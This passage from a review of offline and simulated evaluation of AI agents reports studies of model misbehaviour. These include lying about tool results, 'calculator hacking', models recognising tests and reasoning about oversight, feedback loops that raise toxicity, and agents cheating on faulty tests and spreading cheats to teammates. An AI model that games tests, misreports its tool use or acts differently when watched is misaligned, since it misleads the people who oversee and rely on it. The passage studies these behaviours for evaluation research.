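| 4B, then 4B (control) | 30% | 67% | 27% |
| 4B, then 14B | 30% | 94% | 3% |
| 4B, then 4B (control) | 70% | 49% | 63% |
| 4B, then 14B | 70% | 75% | 34% |
| 14B, then 14B (control) | 30% | 23% | 74% |
| 14B, then 4B | 30% | 90% | 8% |
| 14B, then 14B (control) | 70% | 16% | 86% |
| 14B, then 4B | 70% | 61% | 39% |

A replayed state counts as valid only if every command since the fork matches the recording. The first command differed from the recording after about three-quarters of the early swaps, compared with 35% of the early controls for the smaller model and 6% for the larger one.

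The larger model's runs give the clearest evidence. When the larger model continues its own run from the early fork, 74% of the recorded states remain valid, compared with 8% when the smaller model takes over. For the smaller model, replay would be unreliable even without a swap, because only 27% of states remain valid when it continues its own run. Gonuguntla ran the two models in different compressed number formats, which may explain why the smaller one was so much less repeatable.

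The figures probably exaggerate how misleading a replay would be, because Gonuguntla compared the exact text of commands. Two commands that open the same file in slightly different ways count as a divergence, as does everything after them, even though neither command changes the code. Late swaps changed less than early ones, partly because more of the work was already finished when the second model took over.

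*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) forks runs on a larger scale to train coding agents. It uses 24,000 ordinary runs and alternative continuations from up to four steps in each.

### Five wrong predictions

Gonuguntla also tested whether logs could predict the outcome of a swap. For each swap, the evaluator predicted the result that the second model had got when it did the same task alone. These predictions were right for 97% to 100% of forks, but only because almost every run failed. Three runs upgraded to the larger model succeeded after the evaluator had predicted failure, and two failed after it had predicted success. The evaluator was therefore wrong in all five cases where success was predicted or occurred, while always predicting failure would have been right in two of them.

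Five cases are too few to show that relying on logs is worse than guessing at random. The models solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own. With successes this rare, an evaluator that picked two of the 178 upgraded runs at random would miss all three real successes about 97% of the time. An evaluator with some useful information could easily have missed them too.

There is similarly little evidence on how often a swap changes the outcome. Three swaps turned a failure into a success, two turned a success into a failure, and none of the 359 controls changed the outcome. But the five changes came from only three tasks. If swaps and controls were equally likely to change an outcome, the changes in all three tasks would still come from swaps one time in eight.

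The predicted code changes were also unlike the real ones, with an average similarity between 0.00 and 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Gonuguntla compared each model's original code with what it wrote in a control, the similarity was only 0.31 for the smaller model and 0.53 for the larger one, so even a model's own log is of limited use for predicting its next attempt. These results do not show that replay would pick the wrong router for agents that usually succeed, a question Gonuguntla leaves to future work.

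### Forecasting misbehavior from old conversations

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, starts from recorded conversations but has the new model write its own answers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sample user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and keep each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix). The unreleased model then writes the next answer, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from harassment to lying about what a tool returned. The forecast for each kind is the share of answers that contain it.

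After the release, the researchers apply the same checks to real conversations. The comparison therefore tests how well the researchers predict the rate that the grading model will measure, which may differ from the true rate if the grader makes mistakes.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before its release and revised them after it, once they had improved the simulation but before they looked at the outcomes. The table shows some of the results as rates per 100,000 answers.

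| Misbehavior | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

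In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts.

The method was good at predicting the direction of large changes. The simulation could be compared with OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, on nine kinds of harmful content. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the existing test in 7. In three of its six misses, the existing test predicted no change because it found no extremist content from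 any of the models. When rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, the simulation was right in only 8 of 14 cases, which is only slightly better than chance.

Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. On the published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation has a correlation of 0.88, and a forecast that assumes every rate stays the same as for GPT-5.2 has a correlation of 0.87.

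Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this assumption overall, but it didn't. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior but slightly worse on average. That average depends heavily on a few common behaviors, and the simulation would have had the better average if one of them, fabricating facts, were left out.

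The simulation also had a smaller error than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But counting only those behaviors favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor for each of them, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change. The strongest evidence for the method is that it predicted specific changes, such as the tripling of lies about tools.

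OpenAI doesn't expect replaying records to measure misbehavior that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI already uses the method in its release process for more common behavior, and its safety report on GPT-5.5 also includes estimates based on real user traffic.

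### Old prefixes or an unrealistic environment

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations with the new model differ from the old ones, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model normally runs. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by having GPT-5.4 write new answers in its own conversations after the release. This gives

forecast / actual rate = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / actual rate).

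GPT-5.4 writes the answers in the same simulated environment for both rates in the first ratio, so that ratio measures the effect of the old prefixes. In the second ratio, the prefixes come from the same deployment but the environment differs. The errors can partly cancel if one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1.

The largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8.

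Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was sampling software that differed from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are another possible cause. An answer that uses a browser is a short run in itself, because each page affects what the model does next. If the simulated browser doesn't behave like the real one, the model may use it differently. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from those of other differences in the setup.

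Old prefixes can still be useful. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less.

The prefix error may not stay small. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) proves a bound for a related case, in which a tester grades a fixed set of answers instead of the model's own. The error is at most proportional to the total variation distance between the two sources of answers, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Having the new model write the answer removes that mismatch, but the same reasoning applies to differences between old and new prefixes.

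For rare behavior, this kind of bound is too loose to be reassuring. Suppose a new feature leads to a new kind of conversation that makes up 1% of the total. If the model misbehaved in all of these conversations, the rate would rise by about 1,000 per 100,000, three times the rate of GPT-5.4's most common misbehavior, fabricating facts. The GPT-5 releases didn't produce such a shift, but a major new product could.

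### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times before it finishes, so the environment matters much more than in a chat. Letting an unreleased model use real systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model, GPT-5.4, to simulate the tools.

GPT-5.5 redid the last part of about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI's employees had used its predecessor, GPT-5.4, as a coding agent. The model that simulated the tools had access to the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time of that run, a database of past tool calls and results, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run some commands on the copied code instead of simulating their results.

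To test realism, another model based on GPT-5.4 tried to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 therefore couldn't tell the two apart in the second case, although a more capable model might.

A simulation can look realistic and still give the wrong rate of misbehavior. As a further check, GPT-5.4 redid its own runs with simulated tools and misbehaved at rates close to the real ones. This check resembles one of Gonuguntla's controls because the same model produced the original runs and the new ones. The original run is less useful for simulating tool results if a new model takes a substantially different path. Williams and colleagues give forecasts for GPT-5.5 but don't compare them with its behavior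 after release.

### Whether the model recognizes a test

Using real prefixes largely avoids the risk that a history written by a tester will reveal the test. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations, simulated ones and a collection of standard tests. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each run came from a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for any thoughts about how others might monitor or grade it.

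| Sign of awareness | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the run as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | About 100% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% | None found |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The separate copy mostly relied on obvious clues in the standard tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. These clues make the standard tests easy to recognize, but they don't show how much recognizing a test changes the model's behavior.

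In the simulated conversations, GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model would instead continue from an older model's answers, which might be unusual input for it, and the comparison doesn't test for this.

### One answer or a whole run

Deployment simulation uses the recording only up to the point where the new model starts to write. The test ends with the new model's answer, so that answer can differ completely from the old one without invalidating the test. In a replay of a coding run, by contrast, the agent's next command depends on what its last one did. After an early upgrade in Gonuguntla's study, only 26% of runs matched even the first command in the recording.

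The studies also judged their predictions differently. Gonuguntla asked whether the evaluator could predict the outcome of a particular run, while Williams and colleagues asked how often something would happen across hundreds of thousands of conversations. Errors about individual cases can cancel out when the predictions are combined into a rate. For example, Gonuguntla's evaluator predicted two successes among the 178 upgraded runs. There were three, and it identified none of them. Yet its predicted success rate of 1.1% differed from the true rate of 1.7% by a factor of 1.5, the same as the median error of OpenAI's forecasts. With so few successes this could easily be luck, but it shows that an evaluator can fail to identify which runs succeed and still estimate the success rate fairly well.

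Finally, about half the messages in a chat come from users, whose requests depend largely on their own needs, so replacing a model with a similar one may change later requests only a little. But a coding agent's later history consists almost entirely of its own actions and their results, so replacing the model can change all of it.

Earlier answers can still affect a chat model, as the experiments with planted errors showed. The prefix comparison partly captures this effect, because GPT-5.4's real conversations contain its own earlier answers while the old prefixes contain GPT-5.2's. The error from using the old prefixes was still small. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns instead of one. These findings apply to the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior, and don't show that a single simulated answer can predict whether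 a long conversation will solve the user's problem.

### Reweighting recorded runs

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate how one policy would perform from data produced by another, without running the new policy in the environment. The simplest method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded runs that the new agent would be more likely to produce. The weight of a run is its probability under the new agent divided by its probability under the logging policy. Both probabilities contain the same environmental responses, which cancel, leaving

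w = [π_new(a₁ | h₁) / π_log(a₁ | h₁)] × [π_new(a₂ | h₂) / π_log(a₂ | h₂)] × …

with one ratio for each step. A tester therefore doesn't need a model of the environment.

Suppose people on a booking site pick the date first in 20% of recorded runs, and a new agent would do so in 80%. Runs that start with the date succeed 90% of the time and the others 50%, so the recorded average is 58%. If the agent behaves like the recorded people after this first choice, its true success rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%. To estimate this rate from the records, we weight date-first runs by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the others by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The weighted average is 0.2 × 4 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5, also 82%.

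The weights make the estimate less precise, because a few runs count for much more than the rest. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) defines as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of runs when all weights are equal and is close to 1 when one run has almost all the weight.

The loss of precision multiplies with each step. The average weight is 1, so the effective sample size is roughly the number of runs divided by the mean squared weight. Suppose the mean squared ratio is 1.2 at every step, whatever came before, as it is when the logging policy chooses evenly between two actions and the new agent picks one of them 72% of the time. Over 50 steps, the mean squared weight is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. A log of 100,000 runs would then give about as much precision as 11 runs of the new agent.

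This happened when Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, evaluated a language model's treatment choices using 500 recorded courses of treatment. They had already limited extreme ratios, which affected 47% of steps, but the effective sample size was still 1.9 and one record carried two-thirds of the total weight. Their own estimator uses a learned prediction of future outcomes instead of these weights.

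Doubly robust methods combine weights with predictions. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over the record of

V + w × (r − Q),

where r is the recorded result, Q is the predicted result of the recorded action, and V is the average predicted result of the new agent's choices. The second term corrects the predictions using what actually happened. In the booking example, suppose the model wrongly predicts a 60% success rate for both choices. The average correction is 0.2 × 4 × (0.9 − 0.6) + 0.8 × 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.6), or 0.22, which brings the estimate to the correct 82%. If the predictions are right instead, the corrections average zero, so the estimate is right even with the wrong weights.

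Over many steps, the corrections in a doubly robust estimate still multiply prediction errors by weights that are products of ratios, and these weights can be very large. Accurate predictions keep the corrections small, but the estimate can fail when both the predictions and the weights are poor.

All these weights also require support, meaning that the logging policy must have some chance of taking every action the new agent might take. GUI-Libra's bound has a similar condition. Some methods weight individual states and actions instead of whole runs. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) describes one and notes that more logs don't guarantee a correct estimate if the logging policy never takes some of the actions the new agent might take. If the state includes an agent's whole history, this method still involves the long products, because reaching a particular history requires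 every action in it.

Support is a particular problem for language agents because their actions are free text. Gonuguntla points out that the logging policy gives almost no probability to most text another model might write. The problem is worse if the logging agent always chose its most probable action, because the log then contains no alternative actions for any given history.

For single answers, testers can often avoid weights. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) observes that off-policy evaluation normally assumes nobody can run the new policy, whereas language models produce text cheaply and the expensive part is having people grade it. Deployment simulation therefore runs the new model. For an agent, the tester also needs something to respond to its actions.

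### A learned simulator for language agents

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, trained a simulator on recorded runs to supply the responses to an agent's actions. The agent chooses an action, the simulator generates a compressed numerical version of the next observation, and an adapter translates it into a form the agent can read. These steps repeat until the simulated run ends. The simulator is not trained on recordings of the agent it is used to evaluate.

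Liu and colleagues tested the simulator on four benchmarks: answering questions by searching, doing science experiments in a text game, carrying out household tasks in a text game, and shopping on a simulated website. To get agents of varying quality, they took an existing agent and replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They compared the simulator's estimates with the agents' real scores.

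The rank correlation between estimated and real scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 in five such sets and was 0.81 in a sixth, which combined versions of two agents. The average was 0.82, compared with −0.61 for importance sampling and −0.15 for a doubly robust method. The importance weights varied by 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, and one doubly robust estimate reached about 6 × 10²⁰ for a score that can't exceed 1.

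These agents were easy to rank, however. In each of the five sets, assuming that more random actions mean a lower score would have ranked the agents at least as well as the simulator did. The results show that the simulator can detect large differences in quality, but not that it can distinguish between two competent agents. The estimated scores were also far too high.

| Benchmark | Real score, agent's own actions | Estimate | Real score, random actions | Estimate |
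|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions) | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks), earlier agent | 0.153 | 0.554 | 0.000 | 0.541 |
| ALFWorld, later agent | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

Random actions never completed a household task in the real tests, but the simulator trained for the later ALFWorld agent gave them a score of 0.778. Another simulator, trained on different logs, gave the earlier agent a lower score, 0.554, when it acted normally. A tester comparing the two estimates would therefore prefer random actions to an agent that sometimes succeeds. Liu and colleagues repeated successful runs five times in the training data because such runs were rare, which may explain part of the overestimate.

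The estimates for the later ALFWorld agent differed so little from one another that chance strongly affected their order. Across five random seeds, the rank correlation ranged from −0.50 to 1.00 and was negative for two. Averaging the estimates from all five seeds gave a correlation of 0.80. Among versions of the simulator saved during training, error on held-out recordings had no consistent relation to the accuracy of the estimates. A tester therefore couldn't rely on that error to choose the best simulator, just as the lander's prediction error didn't identify the versions that flew well.

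## Many rounds of feedback: changing rankings and new side effects

OpenAI's forecasts of misbehavior cover only one answer. In longer interactions, a user or another program responds to the answer and the agent tries again, often several times. The extra rounds can change which agent does best and can cause behavior that agents didn't show at the start.

### Eight turns with a simulated user

Most coding benchmarks give an agent a complete bug report and let it work alone until it submits a fix, so it gets feedback from the code repository but not from a user. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 72 tasks with a user played by a language model. Each task began with a request from the user, which was often incomplete. After every turn, automated tests checked the code. If the bug remained, the user's next message depended on the agent's reply and the test results.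 Fifty tasks had one bug and a limit of five turns. The other 22 had a second bug, which the user raised after the first was fixed, and a limit of eight turns.

The table shows how many of the 72 tasks the four best agents overall had solved by the end of each turn.

| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23 | 34 | 45 | 48 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 55 |
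| Claude Opus 5 | 18 | 41 | 48 | 55 | 57 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Grok-4.6 | 13 | 31 | 42 | 48 | 55 | 57 | 57 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 28 | 40 | 51 | 56 | 57 | 58 | 59 |

Fable solved 23 tasks on the first turn and Astra solved 9. Fable also did best on a separate set of 42 ordinary single-turn tasks, solving 33 while the other three models solved 25 to 27. On the multi-turn tasks, Astra was still last of the four after the third turn, but by the eighth it had solved 59, compared with 58 each for Opus and Grok and 55 for Fable.

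A one-task lead is no evidence that Astra is the best of the four. Wu and colleagues compared all 55 pairs of agents, correcting for the number of comparisons, and found that only 5 pairs differed reliably on the first turn and only 5 at the end. The evidence that the order changed is stronger. After the first turn, Astra solved another 50 tasks and Fable another 32. If the two agents' results were independent, this gap of 18 would have a standard error of about 6. Luck probably exaggerates the gap, since this pair stands out among the 55. Fable also refused some tasks, which counted as unsolved at every turn.

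Across all 11 agents, the share of tasks solved on the first turn has a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the share solved by the eighth. For the share solved within two turns, the correlation is 0.78. Part of that higher correlation is automatic, because every task solved by the second turn also counts in the final total, and 11 agents are too few to estimate either figure precisely. Still, much of the change in ranking seems to happen on the second turn, after the user's first reply.

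Astra eventually solved 79% of the tasks it hadn't solved on the first turn, compared with 76% for Grok, 74% for Opus and 65% for Fable. This is exactly the reverse of their order on the first turn. These percentages don't establish that Astra uses feedback better than the others, because an agent that solves the easy tasks on the first turn has harder ones left. A fair comparison would use only the tasks that all four agents failed to solve on the first turn.

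### Users who change during a conversation

Many simulated users describe every problem clearly and correctly guess its cause. To check how realistic this is, Wu and colleagues studied 20,859 sessions from a commercial coding assistant, of which 13,530 changed some code. The user started with a clear description of the symptom and a correct idea of the cause in only 19% of these, and stayed clear and correct for five consecutive turns in only 0.72%.

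Their simulated user therefore changes manner from turn to turn, with the same probabilities as the real users. Two of its eight manners begin with the same message, in which the user suggests a wrong cause. In one, the user drops the idea when the agent gives a good reason, while in the other, the user drops it only when the agent produces evidence, such as a test result. A single-turn test can't show which agents handle stubborn users well, because it ends before the user responds to the agent.

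To measure the effect of these changes, Wu and colleagues ran four agents on the 50 single-bug tasks with both kinds of user. They used a score that rewards early success. A solution on the first of five turns earns 1, each further turn costs 0.2, and a failure earns 0. (A turn in which the agent changes no code, for instance because it asks a question, counts as half.)

| Agent | Always clear and correct | Changing user |
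|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.688 | 0.668 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.656 | 0.580 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 0.628 | 0.562 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.428 | 0.470 |

Three of the four agents looked better with the ideal user than with a changing one, but the ranking of all four stayed the same. These agents differ quite widely in ability, so the choice of user might still matter when a tester compares agents that are closely matched.

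The simulation covers only part of how people adapt. Wu and colleagues drew the sequence of manners before each run so that every agent would meet the same user. A bad answer therefore can't make the user more impatient or less precise, as it might in real use.

### Two grades for the same conversation

More rounds of feedback don't always change how agents rank. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine agents on 2,620 conversations with three requests each. The first request deliberately leaves out details, such as which team's game the user wants to know about, and the agent can ask for them before it answers. A simulated user then makes two follow-up requests that build on the conversation. A language model judged whether the agent had fulfilled each request and graded the whole conversation on five criteria, including consistency, efficiency and correctness.

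| Agent | First request fulfilled | Third request fulfilled | All three fulfilled | Conversation quality (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7% | 68.6% | 39.8% | 0.809 |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1% | 64.8% | 37.7% | 0.685 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.5% | 63.5% | 36.4% | 0.759 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.7% | 62.0% | 33.9% | 0.740 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.8% | 60.1% | 29.0% | 0.709 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.6% | 57.5% | 29.3% | 0.683 |
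| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 50.3% | 25.1% | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6% | 55.5% | 26.0% | 0.817 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.2% | 49.0% | 24.9% | 0.693 |

Success on the first request has a rank correlation of 0.93 with success on the third, and the top four agents are in the same order on both. This result probably differs from that of *UserSWE* because the first request here already includes an exchange with the user, while the first turn in *UserSWE* ends before the user has answered anything.

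All nine agents scored 2 to 16 points lower on the third request than on the first, but some of this drop may come from the grading. The judge is given only the tool results from the current request, so it may mark a correct answer wrong if the answer relies on earlier results. GPT-OSS-120B also often returned its answer in the wrong format, which left the request open.

Conversation quality and the share of all requests fulfilled disagree far more than the first and third requests do, with a rank correlation of only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini had the best quality grade but the second-lowest success rate, so a tester who chose an agent by its quality grade would have chosen badly. GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest tool calls, which helped its grade for efficiency, and it sometimes gave up on the request. With only nine agents, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, so the two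 grades may be more closely related than they appear here. Both grades come from the same closed-loop runs, so feedback can't explain the difference between them. Some disagreements between offline and closed-loop scores may likewise arise because the two tests reward different things.

### A static test that ranks models well

*AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that an offline test can rank agents correctly. It has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about recorded material such as screenshots, robot camera images and videos. Reviewers repaired or removed questions with more than one defensible answer, so the test avoids penalizing valid actions that are missing from the record.

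Gupta and colleagues compared *AgentVQA* with *SpatialWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an interactive test in which a model sees a simulated home or city through a camera and chooses actions such as moving, turning or picking something up. Across 12 models, the score on *AgentVQA*'s spatial planning questions had a rank correlation of 0.895 with success on *SpatialWorld*'s physical tasks. The 95% interval is about 0.66 to 0.97, and even the low end would be useful agreement.

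The evidence is partly against the explanation that some models are simply better at everything, which would make any hard test rank them similarly. The other four kinds of *AgentVQA* question, such as those about games or websites, agreed less well with the interactive test. *AgentVQA* as a whole also had correlations of only 0.67, 0.59 and 0.44 with three general benchmarks. If a single general ability fully explained the correlation of 0.895, that figure would equal the product of the ability's correlations with the two tests, which can't exceed 0.67 if one of them is 0.67.

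This argument treats rank correlations like ordinary ones and assumes that the general benchmark measures general ability perfectly. It doesn't, because Gupta and colleagues used only 150 to 250 questions from each benchmark, which adds random error to the scores and lowers the correlations. General ability could therefore explain more of the agreement than the calculation suggests. A direct check would compare the general benchmarks with *SpatialWorld*.

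The agreement may not extend to models of similar strength. Success on the physical tasks ranged from 0.9% to 14.4% across the 15 models in *SpatialWorld*, but five of them scored between 6.1% and 7.2%. With 655 physical tasks, that gap is only about 7 tasks, less than one standard error, so the order of these five is mostly chance and no other test could be expected to reproduce it. If all five were among the 12 models, and a static test ranked the other seven perfectly but put these five in random order, the correlation would still average 0.93. A static test could therefore reach a correlation of 0.895 without being able to distinguish models of similar strength.

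Feedback may also have had little effect in *SpatialWorld* because the models succeeded mainly at short operations, such as turning on a device. On tasks that combined navigation with handling objects, they succeeded only 4.2% of the time on average. An agent that needs only a few actions has little chance to compound an error or recover from one, so its success may depend mostly on how well it reads the scene. The two rankings could diverge once models can finish longer tasks.

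### Improving one measure and damaging another

Feedback can also change an agent's behavior in ways that a success rate doesn't capture. Reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, often arises in training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts how OpenAI rewarded a "nerdy" style that happened to favor mentions of goblins, then trained new models on the resulting text until several of them kept bringing up goblins. *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that needs no training, in which feedback in the model's context leads it to pursue a stated goal at the expense of something the user didn't mention.

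They distinguished two ways this can happen. In output refinement, the model revises a piece of work in response to feedback on the last version. In policy refinement, it changes its strategy, for instance after an error message blocks the obvious route. In their best-known experiment, which concerned output refinement, an agent based on GPT-4 repeatedly rewrote tweets to make them more engaging, and the tweets also became more toxic.

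*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on the same topics with four models. GPT-3.5 rated how engaging the tweets were, and Google's Perspective API, a program that scores offensive language, measured toxicity. The researchers then checked whether toxicity tended to rise over the rounds of each run. They also tested policy refinement by giving the models tasks with simulated tools, and used GPT-4 to look for unsafe actions.

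| Model | Tweet runs in which toxicity tended to rise | Tool-use runs with unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.0% | 33.1% |

If rewriting had no effect on toxicity, toxicity would still tend to rise in about half the runs by chance. The percentage for GPT-3.5 is therefore weak evidence on its own, although its average upward trend was statistically significant. The other three models show a clear effect. The percentages measure only how often toxicity rose, so they don't indicate how toxic the tweets became.

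The feedback loop measures engagement but not toxicity, so nothing corrects the toxicity when it drifts. A test that grades only the first tweet misses this, because the agent hasn't yet received any feedback.

The tool-use results are harder to attribute to feedback, since an agent can act unsafely before any tool error occurs. In a further experiment, Wan and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool errors per run. GPT-3.5 acted unsafely in 10% of runs without errors, 14% with at most one error and 32% with at most two, but only 8% with at most three. They suggest that frequent errors made the agent give up before it could do harm. GPT-4's rate never rose above the 10% it had without errors. Judging by the percentages, each setting had only about 50 runs, so the peak for GPT-3.5 needs confirmation.

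All four models are old. *COBALT* (2026) provides some newer evidence from programming, where a model receives test results and revises its code. Some of the tests are wrong, so a model with a correct program has to keep it even when it fails them. Even the latest models in the study often followed the incorrect feedback. Extra training on such cases helped but didn't solve the problem.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

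Feedback can also come from other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to find out whether cheating spreads within teams. Each agent received a programming problem with one visible test that expected a wrong answer, and was told not to write code to get around the tests. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or report the fault. A cheating agent made the test pass, usually by returning the expected wrong answer.

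In most experiments the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and 7% of them cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read a file of one another's submissions, each labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The contrast between 7% and 94% overstates the effect of the teammate's cheat. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents that received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. A later experiment held the instructions constant and varied only the number of accepted cheats in the file.

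| Model | No cheats | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

The effect is still very large, and it reverses the order of two models. GPT-4.1 cheated less often than GPT-5.6 Terra when the file contained no cheats, and much more often when it contained one. Each percentage comes from 78 agents, so the difference without cheats could be due to chance, but the difference with one cheat is too large to be chance.

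A low cheating rate among isolated agents can therefore become a high rate in a team. Suppose each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round. The chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%. If the rest of the team then sees the accepted cheat, Vaid's rates of 94% and 4% imply that about 66% of agents cheat in the second round. Real teammates working on the same problem aren't independent, so it is more likely that none of them cheats.

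Agents often cheated even after seeing another agent's cheat rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. Every correct program failed the faulty test, and agents could learn how to pass it even from a rejected cheat. A warning from an honest teammate worked better, but mainly when the cheat had no label. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, while 82% copied one labeled as accepted.

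Like the self-conditioning described earlier, the effect seems to depend on what is in an agent's context. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, although the file was now empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first problem had come with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to that baseline.

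Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. The file carried no labels. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings, but reached only 12% when they did. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the cheating doesn't always persist.

Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. This may not be true of Claude models in general. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Vaid, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. It also found that agents based on small open models could induce cheating in stronger commercial ones.

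Testing an agent alone, however many times, never produces a history that contains a teammate's accepted cheat. This is the same coverage problem, except that other agents create the situation missing from the test, so even an agent that makes no mistakes itself can end up in it.

A tester can plant a cheat in a single agent's file, as Vaid did in most of the experiments, but the result depends on who wrote the cheat. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. A tester who relied on experimenter-written cheats would have greatly underestimated how readily cheating spreads.

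## Test designs that would narrow the gap

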